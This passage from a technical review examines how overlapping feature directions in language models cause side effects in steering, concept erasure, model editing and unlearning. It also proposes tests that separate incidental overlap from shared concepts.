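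In a second test, GPT-5-mini had to pick the more related of two feature pairs. The researchers matched each of 3,800 high-overlap pairs with a pair from the same layer whose descriptions were about equally similar but whose overlap was below 0.1. GPT-5-mini picked the high-overlap pair 64.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. It would reach that rate if it recognized a real link in about 29 per cent of cases and chose at random in the rest. The 29 per cent estimate is close to the 27.7 per cent from the first test, although the calculation is very simplified and the two tests used different samples.

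So overlap reflects some relationships that short descriptions miss. Some of the links the judges found are in spelling. One latent responds to "acher" and another to researchers who study the minimum wage, one of whom is named Wascher. In another pair, one latent responds to playing cards and the other to the economist Card. The shared component may be the word form, as with the two meanings of "bank".

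Other pairs may reflect associations in the text. Neither judge saw a link between a latent for "Beethoven" and one for words of frustration. The researchers suggest the two might occur together because of accounts of Beethoven's deafness. If so, their overlap would resemble that of "December" and "Christmas".

Neither judge could find an association in more than 70 per cent of the pairs. Examples include New Guinea with file compression, and the cloudiness of liquids with particular musicians. Gong and colleagues argue that overlaps which recur across models are unlikely to be accidents of training. They contrast their findings with the account by Lecomte and colleagues, in which features land on the same neuron by chance.

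Recurrence across models makes a purely random origin less likely, but co-occurrence in similar training text could produce the recurrence without any hidden concept. Some matches may also be coincidental, because the researchers matched latents by their descriptions and each dictionary contains tens of thousands of them. Running the same search on pairs with low overlap would show how often chance matches occur.

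### Overlap that follows meaning

The overlaps between scales such as kind–cruel and soft–hard agree closely with people's judgements, unlike overlaps between unrelated features. Kozlowski and colleagues tested the side effects of these overlaps with 301 ordinary words. To move "winter" towards "beautiful", they added the beautiful–ugly direction to the word's embedding, at 35 per cent of the embedding's length, and then restored the original length. Before and after the change, they measured the probabilities the model gave to "kind" and "cruel" when asked which it associated more with "winter". Moving the word towards "beautiful" also shifted the model's answers towards "kind".

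They repeated this for every pair among the 28 scales in three Gemma 3 models. In the one-billion-parameter model, the side effects between the most closely aligned scales averaged about ten percentage points. The effects were smaller in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models but still rose with overlap. The relationships were similar but somewhat weaker in Llama and Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters.

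Kozlowski and Boutyline moved the experiment to the middle layers, where researchers more often steer. They used 32 scales and 360 words in Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters. They changed the activations only at the positions of the word being rated, so that the steering would not act directly on the position where the model gives its answer.

The side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the intended effects were also about ten times smaller. The researchers conclude that the larger model is harder to steer in general, so the smaller side effects may not mean that its features are better separated. A fair comparison of steering or ablation in small and large models needs the ratio of the side effect to the intended effect.

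The scales also have more in common than their pairwise overlaps show. Just three directions accounted for more than 45 per cent of the scales' combined variance in the smaller model and more than 33 per cent in the larger one. If all 32 scales had been at right angles, no three directions could have accounted for more than 9.4 per cent. Unintended changes along these scales should therefore fall into a few broad patterns, such as a general shift towards "good".

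Side effects rise with overlap both for these scales, which people regard as related, and for the pairs that Gong and colleagues chose because the features' descriptions seemed unrelated. We therefore can't use side effects to distinguish a shared concept from incidental overlap. The two sets of results also don't show how much of the overlap in a whole model follows meaning, because one group started from scales that people commonly use, and Gong and colleagues excluded pairs with similar meanings.

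### Erasing a concept from neurons and from latents

If crowding causes collateral damage, removing a concept through latents should be more precise than removing it through neurons. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in Gemma-2-2B and repeated the comparison in a DeepSeek-R1 model. The concepts were categories from five labelled datasets: parts of speech, types of named entity, news topics, emotions, and the classes of DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia.

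For each category in a dataset, the first test selected the 80 neurons with the highest average activation, then measured what share of them was common to all categories. For the four parts of speech, the share was about 38 per cent. It fell to about 18 per cent when the test used the top latents from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, and fell further with a dictionary of about 65,000. Many latents still responded strongly to every category.

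*Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that a neuron can respond to two categories at different strengths, so it also measured how well each unit's activations separate the categories, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. For news topics, neurons averaged 0.37, the smaller dictionary 0.65 and the larger one 0.71. The averages for emotions were closer together, at 0.32, 0.43 and 0.45. The measure may somewhat overstate how well latents separate categories, because any unit whose activations all come from one category scores 1, even if it fired on only a single text.

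For the erasure experiments, the researchers used one method that masks every strongly activated unit and four that only weaken units. One of the four, their own method APP, estimates the probability that an activation of a given size came from the target category and reduces the activation by that proportion. For example, APP would lower an activation of 5 to 1 if the probability were 80 per cent. It leaves unusual activations unchanged. Another of the four, AURA, weakens each unit by a fixed factor based on how well the unit detects the target.

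The precision of an erasure is the target's loss of accuracy minus the average loss for the other categories. A value of 0 means the others lost as much, on average, as the target.

| Dataset | APP on neurons | APP on latents | Masking neurons | Masking latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 22.4 | 30.2 | 11.5 | 0 |
| News topics | 34.7 | 60.1 | 9.6 | 60.2 |
| Emotions | 5.1 | 23.1 | 3.8 | 12.0 |
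| DBpedia classes | 11.3 | 39.9 | 16.9 | 27.5 |
| Named entities | 7.9 | 50.7 | 13.4 | 38.2 |

*Precision of erasure in Gemma-2-2B, in percentage points, as Fereidouni and colleagues report it. The latents come from a dictionary of about 65,000, with 93 active on average.*

Each method had 40 comparisons between latents and neurons, across four dictionaries, five datasets and two measures. Using latents was more precise in 38 comparisons with APP and all 40 with AURA, but in only 19 with full masking. Masking latents was more precise than masking neurons in 15 of 20 comparisons by accuracy, but in only 4 of 20 by the model's confidence in its answers.

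In a test on news topics, masking latents reduced accuracy on the target topic by 60.2 points more than on the others, but it reduced confidence by only 0.6 points more. The model still tended to choose the right answer on the other topics, but its confidence fell almost as much as on the target. Someone who measured only accuracy would have missed most of the damage to the other topics.

Masking latents still did less harm to the model's general ability than masking neurons. With the dictionary in the table, masking latents raised perplexity by 1.7 to 5.5, depending on the dataset, while masking neurons raised it by 10.9 to 23.6. APP on latents raised it by at most 0.34.

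These results fit the idea that unrelated features share neurons and that a dictionary partly separates them, but they don't establish it, because the categories in each dataset are related. A latent that the model uses for grammar in general would appear among the top 80 for both nouns and verbs, and masking it would damage both because they share a concept. All four dictionaries showed a complete lack of precision for parts of speech, which could come from latents of this kind or from latents that still mix unrelated features.

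### How far to trust the dictionary

All of this assumes that latents correspond to features in the model. Researchers have found several reasons they may not, and some of these can create or hide overlap.

Splitting one feature among several latents can inflate a count of overlapping pairs. If the features for French and baseball overlap, and the dictionary splits each into three latents with similar directions, that one overlap appears as nine overlapping pairs of latents. The 459,229 pairs that Gong and colleagues examined may therefore represent far fewer independent cases. This wouldn't necessarily bias the percentages, but it would make them less certain than the number of pairs suggests.

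*Absorption* is more troublesome, because it can create overlap in the dictionary that the model doesn't have. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) studies both problems. In absorption, a latent for a specific case also represents the general feature, so the general latent doesn't fire on that case. For example, a dictionary might have a general latent for words that begin with "s" and a specific one for the word "short". The general latent should fire on "short" but doesn't, because the specific latent's direction already includes the information about the first letter.

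The sparsity penalty can be lower when a single latent combines features that occur together. Suppose the model represents "begins with s" and "short" in directions g and s, both of length 1 and at right angles, and both features have strength 1 on the word "short". The activations are then g + s. With one latent for each feature, each latent has an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. With a single latent in the direction (g + s)/√2, the activation is about 1.41, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the combined latent. TopK has a similar effect, since combining the two frees a place for another latent.

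The combined latent overlaps with the general one by 0.71, although the two features in the model don't overlap. The latents' descriptions, "words beginning with s" and "the word short", might seem only loosely related, so a search for overlapping latents with dissimilar descriptions could pick up such pairs. Subtracting the general latent would also leave the first-letter information for "short" in place, because that latent doesn't fire on the word. A researcher might conclude that the model handles "short" separately, when the dictionary caused the result.

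The latents in a dictionary also depend on chance and on the researcher's choices. Gong and colleagues note that latents change with the dictionary's size and training settings, and they cite Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). If a second dictionary for the same layer has no overlapping latents for French and baseball, the first dictionary may have created the overlap. This is less of a concern for the pairs that recur in Pythia and GPT-2 small, because they appear in dictionaries for two different models. However, training rewards sparsity in both dictionaries, so absorption could produce similar pairs in both.

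A latent with a clear description also doesn't prove that training gave the model a corresponding feature, and an overlap between two such latents doesn't show that the model learned to place them together. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), a second study that Gong and colleagues cite, Heap and colleagues fitted dictionaries to networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, yet the latents could still be interpretable, likely in part because some patterns in text survive when it passes through random weights. Repeating the search for overlapping pairs in an untrained copy of Pythia would show how many appear without training.

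A dictionary may also lack latents for features that the model represents, because it reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly. Suppose a dictionary has latents for Paris and Lyon, which overlap by 0.5, but none for "French city". A researcher would find no third latent that explains the overlap and could mistake it for an incidental one. For French and baseball, the missing latent might represent something that neither description mentions, such as the style of newspaper reports. The absence of a common latent is therefore weaker evidence than the presence of one that later layers use for both.

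## Damage to unrelated knowledge in model editing and unlearning

The experiments so far changed a network's activations while it was running. Model editing, which corrects single facts, and unlearning, which removes knowledge, change the weights instead, and this affects every later input that uses those weights. Researchers can use either method to study overlap without a dictionary of latents, by editing or removing one piece of knowledge and testing whether the model still has the rest.

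### How an edit to one fact reaches another

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, calculated how much an edit to one fact affects others. The first weight matrix in an MLP block produces the neurons' activations, and the second, W, turns these into the block's output. The paper treats W as a memory, as earlier work on editing did. When a model reads "Marie Curie", the neurons' activations at the last token of her name are the *key*, k. The output, Wk, is the *value*, which contains what the block has stored about her.

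Suppose a researcher wants the model to answer that Curie was born in Paris, not Warsaw. The first step is to find a new value, vₑ, that produces this answer. The second is to change W so that Curie's key, kₑ, gives vₑ. The value has to change by δ = vₑ − Wkₑ, and the simplest way to achieve this is

W′ = W + δ kₑᵀ / (kₑ·kₑ)

This is a *rank-one* edit. It adds the same vector, δ, to every output of the block, scaled by how well the input matches kₑ. For Curie's key, the scale is 1. For another key, kⱼ, it is (kₑ·kⱼ)/(kₑ·kₑ), which is 0 only if the two keys are at right angles.

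Raw keys are rarely close to perpendicular because they tend to share a large component. For example, two equally frequent keys, (10, 1) and (10, −1), have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the simple edit would pass 98 per cent of the change from one to the other. ROME and MEMIT, two widely used editing methods, avoid most of this by whitening the keys, which rescales the space so that keys from ordinary text have the same average squared size in every direction. In the example, the average squared sizes are 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The keys become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, so editing one no longer affects the other.

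In general, the whitened key is x = C^(−1/2) k, where C is the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of text. The editing method looks for the update that produces δ for Curie's key and disturbs the outputs for ordinary text as little as possible. In the whitened space, ordinary text uses every direction equally. An update that also responded to directions at right angles to xₑ would disturb other outputs without helping the edit. The best update therefore responds only along xₑ, and the value of any other fact shifts by

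p δ, where p = (xₑ·xⱼ) / (xₑ·xₑ)

In terms of the original keys, p is kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ divided by kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ. If p is 0.1, the other person's value also receives a tenth of the change meant for Curie, which moves it slightly towards "Paris". As with steering, the effect is proportional to the overlap, not to its square.

Hu and colleagues treat any p other than 0 as superposition. But a key is a whole pattern of activations, which can contain many features. The formula gives the same damage whether Curie's key and another chemist's overlap because both contain a feature for chemists or because unrelated features in the two keys overlap.

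### Which facts overlap

Hu and colleagues measured p between 128 facts stored in all eleven models they tested, which ranged from GPT-2 small to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They estimated C from Wikipedia. In every layer of every model, p averaged zero and most values were close to zero, but a few were much larger.

Large overlaps were rarer in larger models. In the first layer, the twentieth-largest value of p was 0.61 in GPT-2 small, 0.53 and 0.35 in two larger versions of GPT-2, and 0.07 in GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. Hu and colleagues describe the trend with *kurtosis*, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare extreme values. Kurtosis generally rose with size within three families of models, and they interpret this rise as a sign of weaker superposition. But halving every value of p would leave the kurtosis unchanged, so it doesn't measure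 how large the overlaps are.

Part of the trend also follows from whitening. Whitened keys from ordinary text have an average squared length equal to the number of neurons in the block. For a key of average length, the typical size of p across that text must be one divided by the square root of the number of neurons, however training has arranged the facts. That is about 0.018 for the 3,072 neurons of a block in GPT-2 small, and about 0.008 for the 16,384 in GPT-J. A wider block would therefore have smaller overlaps on average even if its facts were no better organised. This effect of width doesn't explain why the largest overlaps become rarer.

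The largest overlaps seem to depend on how names end. In the first layer of GPT-J, seven pairs have a p of 1.00 in both directions, and the next-highest value is 0.13. Three pairs are two names for the same place or institution, such as "Croatia" and "Independent State of Croatia". The other four are Mayakovsky with Bukovsky, Ulyanov with Nekrasov, Trabaud with Rambaud, and "Mac OS X 10.1" with "Windows 8.1".

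Hu and colleagues conclude that these facts are closely related, and say that an edit in this layer making Mayakovsky a native speaker of French would do the same to Bukovsky. But the researchers took each key at the last token of the name, and in all seven pairs the names end alike. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP side by side in each layer, so its first MLP block receives only the current token. Two names with the same last token must therefore have the same key there. The pair with a p of 0.13 is "Windows 2000" and "Honda S2000".

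These overlaps come from word form, as with the two meanings of "bank", and are weak evidence of how models store facts about Russian writers. Editing methods usually change later layers, where the key can also reflect the earlier words of a name. MEMIT, for example, changes layers 4 to 8 in Llama 3 8B.

### Does the damage keep growing?

Methods such as ROME and MEMIT can leave a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits in sequence. Hu and colleagues say that superposition is the fundamental reason, because interference accumulates linearly. After n edits, the value of an unrelated fact has shifted by

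p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ + … + pₙδₙ

This sum grows in proportion to n if the terms mostly point the same way. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the sum grows only as the square root of n. An average p of zero suggests cancellation, which would make the damage much smaller. The table shows both cases for edits of size 1 and a typical p of 0.008, the figure calculated for GPT-J.

| Number of edits | Shift if the terms point in random directions | Shift if they all point the same way |
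|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 78 |

*Calculated shift in the value of one unrelated fact, as a multiple of the size of one edit.*

But a zero average over all pairs doesn't guarantee cancellation for any particular fact. If a researcher edits the birthplaces of 1,000 scientists, a fact about another scientist could have a small positive p with most of them. The changes δ may also share a direction, for instance if many edits write the same new answer.

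Later work suggests that edits do have something in common. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) separates the interference between edits into a part due to their shared average and a part due to their differences. Subtracting the average removes the first part. In models that handle both images and text, *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) found that successive edits were mostly positively correlated. Later edits kept changing the same small set of weights, so their effects added up.

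The weights themselves can grow even faster than linearly. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, show that each rank-one edit changes the squared size of W by

(‖vₑ‖² − ‖Wkₑ‖²) / ‖kₑ‖²

The new value tends to be longer than the old one, so W grows. With a larger W, the method produces still longer values for later edits, which enlarge W further. W therefore grows roughly exponentially, as Liu and colleagues observed with MEMIT in Llama 3 and GPT-J. Their analysis and experiments omitted whitening, so the keys probably overlapped more than in the usual version.

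*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) also reports that every edit enlarged the edited matrices in Llama 3 8B. With MEMIT, the matrices grew to more than ten times their original size in tests of up to 10,000 edits.

Growing weights can damage a model even when the edited fact and the lost one have no special link. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, describe another general cause. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a change that is small overall can still exceed the normal signal in a direction where activations vary little. In their measurements, a single edit often did this in many directions at once. They found that weight-editing methods consistently damaged core abilities, while retrieving the new facts and giving them to the model as text worked better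 in every condition.

To test their explanation, Hu and colleagues edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME and found that its confidence in unrelated facts declined until those facts were lost. Linear accumulation, growing weights and damage in weak directions would all produce such a decline. It would be better evidence for their explanation if facts with a larger p were lost first, but the experiment doesn't show this.

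### Attempts to shield other facts

If overlap between keys causes the damage, an edit that avoids the keys of other facts should prevent it. AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, collects a sample of keys to preserve and restricts each edit to their *null space*, the directions at right angles to all of them. Multiplying such an edit by any preserved key gives zero, so in theory the corresponding values don't change.

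In practice, the preserved keys may leave no direction completely free. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if the preserved keys use it less than a set threshold (*FisherEdit*, 2026). An edit can still disturb the small components those keys have along that direction. The sample of preserved keys also can't include every fact, so the null space is only an estimate (*FedAlphaEdit*, 2026).

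*BetaEdit* (2026) measured the disturbance to preserved knowledge over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. With AlphaEdit, the disturbance kept growing and was often larger than with MEMIT, which, unlike AlphaEdit, doesn't use a null space.

Other methods try to keep the edits from disturbing one another:

- *O-Edit* (2024) places successive edits in subspaces at right angles. It reports that keeping the total change to the weights small is necessary but not sufficient, and that the choice of subspace matters most.
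- *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reduces the overlap between the vectors that edits write, so that they don't reinforce one another even if their keys overlap.
- *EvoEdit* (2025) updates the null space after each batch of edits, so that later edits also avoid the keys of earlier ones.

Liu and colleagues instead rescale each new value to the typical length of a new value in the unedited model. This keeps δ from growing without changing the edit's key, so p stays the same. On average, their method delayed collapse more than fourfold and raised editing success from 51.9 to 89.3 per cent. Much of the collapse therefore seems to depend on the size of the edits, not just the overlaps.

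The method didn't prevent all the damage. After more than 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the score for leaving other facts intact fell from 89.8 to 60.4, compared with 50.0 for AlphaEdit and 49.0 for MEMIT. The score is based on questions from the CounterFact dataset about subjects that have the same true answer as the edited one, such as other people who speak French. A low score can therefore reflect damage to a shared concept, and it doesn't measure how much unrelated facts were damaged.

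### Entities that nobody asked to remove

Unlearning usually relies on further training rather than a formula for W, but overlap should matter there too. A training step on one input also makes a rank-one change to a single weight matrix, and that change affects another input in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs' raw keys. Since raw keys have a lot in common, we should expect some damage to almost every input, and more to those with keys similar to the trained input's.

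Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, measured this collateral damage in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They compared the models' representations of thousands of entities, such as people, companies, medical terms and social groups. They counted two entities as overlapping if the cosine similarity between their whitened representations reached 0.9 in at least one layer. They then unlearned one set of entities and tested the models on overlapping entities outside that set.

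The twelve settings combined two models, three sources of test entities and two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse to make the original answers less likely, and negative preference optimization trains the model to avoid those answers. Before and after unlearning, the models answered three questions about each entity: what it is, what category it belongs to and what it is associated with. Another language model scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

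| Average loss in answer score | Overlapping entities unlearned | Equally many random entities unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| Test entities | 0.331 | 0.052 |
| Separate group of unrelated entities | 0.082 | 0.027 |

*Averages over the twelve settings, as Li and colleagues report them. Nobody asked the models to forget the entities in either row.*

The damage to the test entities was larger in Llama (0.325 to 0.569) than in Qwen (0.145 to 0.358). The models often still answered fluently. For example, after one round of unlearning, a model described "Military" as a first-person shooter video game.

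The test entities often lost more than the entities the researchers had set out to remove. Based on the published scores, the unlearned entities lost about 0.29 on average, and they lost less than the test entities in eight of the twelve settings. If damage spread only from one entity to one neighbour, in proportion to an overlap below 1, the neighbour should lose less. One explanation is that each test entity overlapped with several unlearned ones and was damaged by the removal of each. In one test with Llama, the test entities lost 0.117 when each overlapped with one unlearned entity and 0.417 when each overlapped with sixteen.

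Li and colleagues argue that the paired entities are not obviously related in meaning. Their names share few words, with an average overlap of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average similarity of the names' text embeddings was 0.657, which they call moderate. They give no figure for random pairs, so it is hard to say how closely related the entities are. Gong and colleagues, using a different embedding model, counted latents as unrelated only if their similarity was at most 0.40. Some of Li and colleagues' pairs may therefore share a concept.

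The comparison with random entities has a similar weakness. Both requests named the same number of entities, but the random ones may have differed from the test entities in meaning as well as in representation. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not match the two requests by how much the model forgot. Similar entities may be easier to unlearn together because their updates push the weights in similar directions, while updates for random entities partly cancel.

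In the table, unlearning the overlapping entities also did three times as much damage to the unrelated group, which suggests that the two requests differed in strength. If we strengthened the random request until it did the same damage to that group, and its other effects grew in proportion, the test entities would lose about 0.16. The loss of 0.331 from unlearning the overlapping entities would then be twice as large, rather than more than six times as large.

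It is also unclear how closely the entities overlap when the model answers questions about them. Li and colleagues examined 30 pairs in Llama, in the layers where they had detected the overlap. The average cosine similarity was 0.9996 for the names alone. When the names appeared in questions, the context used to measure the damage, it fell to 0.263, compared with about 0.13 for control pairs that included an unrelated entity.

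Li and colleagues restored most of the lost knowledge with further training that also pushed the overlapping representations apart. This training included the correct answers about the damaged entities, so the recovery does not confirm that overlap caused the loss. In a smaller test, training on those answers alone restored more of the knowledge, with an average score of 0.883 instead of 0.800, but it also brought back more of what the researchers had meant to remove. The two groups of entities are evidently hard to treat separately, but this would be true whether they shared a concept or only dimensions.

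### Training models to keep biology apart

Li and colleagues compared different requests to one model, whereas Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, made the same request to several. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia, and varied how separate biology was from everything else in each model. Biology articles made up about 3.7 per cent of the text.

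The researchers separated biology by reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for it. During separated training, biology articles could change only the reserved part. The researchers switched that part off for a random tenth of the other articles, so the model had to learn to work without it. The remaining articles trained the whole network. The six models used this procedure for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training.

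The researchers averaged each model's final-layer activations over each article and compared the vectors for biology with those for other subjects. On three measures, the biology vectors became more separate from the others as the share of separated training rose, with the largest change between 40 and 60 per cent.

They then made every model forget biology with three standard methods, none of which used information about the reserved part. They compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, an increase of 0.4 in the loss on biology text, and measured how much the loss on other text increased.

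| Unlearning method | How much less damage the most separated models suffered |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on biology, normal training on other text | about 4 times less |
| Pushing activations on biology text towards random directions | about 4 times less |
| Moving the weights away from their old values while training on other text | about 1.3 times less |

*Damage to other text, compared with the model trained normally throughout, as Wybitul and colleagues report it.*

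The third result is weak because the differences between models were within the margin of error. With the second method, the damage was very small in every model, and the model with 20 per cent separated training did about as well as the most separated ones. Still, the most separated models did better with all three methods, and the data and unlearning methods were the same for every model. This is better evidence that entanglement causes damage than a correlation within one model would be.

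Confining biology to its own neurons doesn't show which kind of entanglement matters, because it should reduce both incidental overlap, say between cell division and baseball, and the use of shared concepts. A normally trained model could use one feature for "population" in articles about both bacteria and cities, and unlearning biology might damage it for both. In a separated model, biology might have its own copy of that feature, so the original would survive. The measures of separation would rise whether incidental overlap or concept sharing fell, since they compare whole articles without identifying what the articles have in common.

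The training procedure also puts knowledge of biology in a small, known part of the network, which might by itself make unlearning easier. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement without changing something else too.

The study also tested knowledge close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry. Unlearning damaged these subjects more than the other text, as one would expect if shared concepts caused some of the damage. But the unlearning methods also trained on examples of the other text to protect it, and not on medicine or chemistry, which may explain the difference. With gradient ascent, damage to these subjects was again about four times as large in the normally trained model as in the most separated models. With the random-direction method, there was no clear pattern.

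### Damage between related concepts

Other researchers use "entanglement" for connections that clearly involve meaning. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate images from text. They treat a concept such as "horse" as the region of activation space that contains the activations from all prompts that produce a picture of a horse. A concept's entanglement is the fraction of its region shared with other concepts. An erasure method that moves every activation in the region also moves those in the shared part. They prove, under some assumptions about how smoothly images depend on activations, that the minimum damage to other concepts grows in proportion to the shared fraction.

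None of the thirteen methods the researchers tested both erased a concept thoroughly and preserved its neighbours. The most thorough method scored 32 out of 100 for preserving neighbours after erasing "castle", which had an estimated entanglement of 0.27, and 2 after erasing "dog", which had an estimate of 0.89. The researchers chose the neighbours, such as "puppy" and "labrador", from candidates with related meanings. We expect "dog" and "puppy" to share features, so we can infer little from this damage about unrelated concepts.

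Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, define entanglement using text rather than the model's internals. They built a network of characters, places and objects from the Harry Potter books, linking those that appear together, and a similar one for US senators from Wikipedia. A question gets a high score if it mentions many entities that are close to the central ones in this network. Two entities that the text does not associate would therefore not be linked, even if the model stored them along overlapping directions.

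Shah and colleagues made four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, forget each subject. They asked which targeted facts would survive, so their results concern differences within the forgotten subject, not damage outside it. Before unlearning, the models recalled highly connected facts more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method, which trained the models to give generic answers, weakened this relationship but did not reverse it, leaving correlations of 0.16 to 0.33.

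The other method combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs. It reversed the relationship, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.25, so more connected facts were less likely to survive. The researchers suggest that connected facts depend on the same weights. Gradient ascent on one fact would then also damage the facts related to it, and the most connected facts would be damaged most often.

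To test whether the connections cause this pattern, they rewrote questions to mention more connected entities, for example by replacing a pronoun with a character's name. For questions with low scores, this raised recall from 0.11 to 0.69 after the first unlearning method and lowered it from 0.13 to 0.04 after the second. Rewriting questions with high scores to mention fewer connected entities lowered recall after the first method and raised it after the second.

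However, the rewriting changed the question and not the connections inside the model. An extra name could help a model recall a fact it still has, but it could also trigger whatever the second method trained the model to do in response to names from the forgotten subject. The experiment shows that the wording of a question affects what an unlearned model recalls, but it is weaker evidence about how the model stores the facts.

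## Tests that separate incidental overlap from a shared concept

If removing French makes a model worse at answering baseball questions but hardly changes its arithmetic or cooking advice, general damage is unlikely. The cause could still be incidental overlap, an association in the training text, or a shared concept. Five tests can help tell these apart, two of which require training new models. Each test can give the same result for more than one cause, so a conclusion requires several.

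### Looking for a shared latent

If French and baseball share a concept, a good dictionary should contain a latent for it. This latent should activate strongly on both kinds of text, and removing it alone should damage both abilities and any others that depend on the concept. If the overlap is incidental, French and baseball should activate separate latents, and removing any third latent should not damage both abilities.

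To run the test, a researcher lists the latents that are more active on both French and baseball texts than on other texts, subtracts them one at a time, and measures the model's French and baseball abilities each time. Subtracting random latents of similar strength gives a baseline.

A latent that fires on both kinds of text is weak evidence by itself, because interference can make the French latent fire on baseball.

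The way a researcher chooses the latent can also bias the result. Some standard scores use a probe to choose latents and then use the same probe to measure the effect of ablating them. Shi and colleagues describe an audit by Chanin in which such scores ranked 11 of 35 trained dictionaries above one that had the exact feature values. It is safer to choose the latent on one set of texts and measure the damage in the model's answers on another. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test of dictionaries on synthetic data, reports that these scores are also so noisy that fine comparisons between dictionaries require many training runs.

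A latent may also look convincing for reasons that have little to do with what the dictionary learned. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries in which some parameters stayed at or near their random starting values. These did nearly as well as ordinary dictionaries on how well a latent's description predicts its activity (0.87 versus 0.90), and about the same on one test of causal editing (0.73 versus 0.72). On the name-completion task, however, a dictionary with random directions did markedly worse. A researcher should therefore repeat the search with a random dictionary and discount the shared latent if this second search finds one that works as well.

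A dictionary can miss a shared concept even if one of its latents has the right direction, because that latent may not fire when the concept is present. In a toy experiment by Bal, 22 latents matched known features with an overlap above 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of them never fired when their feature was present, and in a degraded dictionary, up to 17 never did. Projecting out the latent's direction is therefore a useful additional test.

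Latents can also stop firing when a text activates many others. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) added the directions of randomly chosen latents to a model's activations and counted how many of the original latents stopped firing. In some layers, the losses were about as large as those in real prompts, but they did not follow the same trend across layers, so interference is probably only part of the cause. A shared latent may therefore fire on short texts about French or baseball but not on longer ones.

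### Comparing the damage with the overlap

Projecting out French should remove a share of the baseball signal equal to the squared overlap, whatever caused the overlap. This comparison can show whether overlap is large enough to explain the damage. To see whether chance could explain the overlap itself, a researcher can use a formula from *SynthSAEBench*. With N random directions in D dimensions, the probability that one feature's largest overlap with any other is at most x is

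F(x²)^(N − 1)

where F(x²) is the probability that two random directions have a squared overlap of at most x². For 32,768 features in 768 dimensions, this gives the same typical largest overlap as before, about 0.15. Doubling the number of features raises it only to 0.16, but doubling the width lowers it to 0.11. The paper notes that even optimally placed directions would do no better in practice, so a larger overlap needs a cause other than lack of room.

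The way the damage is divided among questions can help to identify that cause. Take Paris = (a + c)/√2 and Lyon = (b + c)/√2 again, where c stands for "French city". Projecting out Paris removes 25 per cent of Lyon's signal, but the loss is uneven:

- The readout along c falls from 0.71 to 0.35, so Lyon loses half of what it has in common with Paris.
- The readout along b stays at 0.71, so Lyon keeps everything specific to it.

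The model should therefore get worse at saying which country Lyon is in but still answer questions that depend only on b. If baseball has the same overlap with French but later layers read it only along its own direction, all baseball questions should lose the same 25 per cent of their signal. Reporting only the average loss would hide this difference.

Another check is to remove only the part of the French direction that is perpendicular to the baseball direction. If the baseball answers get worse by just as much, the overlap did not cause the damage. Instead, the baseball answers may depend on the output of a French feature, or the replacement value may be one the network does not normally produce.

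Errors in the estimated directions make the predicted damage too small. If each estimate has an overlap of 0.8 with the true direction and the errors are unrelated, the measured overlap is 0.64 times the true one. The predicted damage is then 0.64², or 41 per cent, of what it should be. Thresholds and repair by later layers can also make the loss of accuracy out of proportion to the loss of signal, so it helps to measure the baseball readout in the layer where the feature is removed, as well as the final answers.

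Some parts of a direction may also affect a model's output much more than others. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues isolated the part of a concept's vector most closely tied to the output. This part contained 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. Replacing it with the corresponding part of another concept's vector brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while replacing the rest of the vector did so in 5 per cent. So two features could overlap heavily in parts that hardly affect the output, and removing one would then do less damage than their overlap suggests. Gurnee and colleagues used a company's own models, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

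### Matched controls

A researcher can test the effect of overlap by comparing pairs of features that differ in overlap but are equally related in meaning, equally frequent and equally likely to occur together. If overlap causes the damage, removing one feature should damage the other more in pairs with more overlap. A second comparison holds overlap constant and varies how related the features are in meaning. If only overlap matters, the damage should be equal in related and unrelated pairs. If a shared concept also matters, related pairs should show more damage on questions that depend on that concept.

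| Pair | Low overlap | High overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Little damage | Damage close to the squared overlap, spread evenly |
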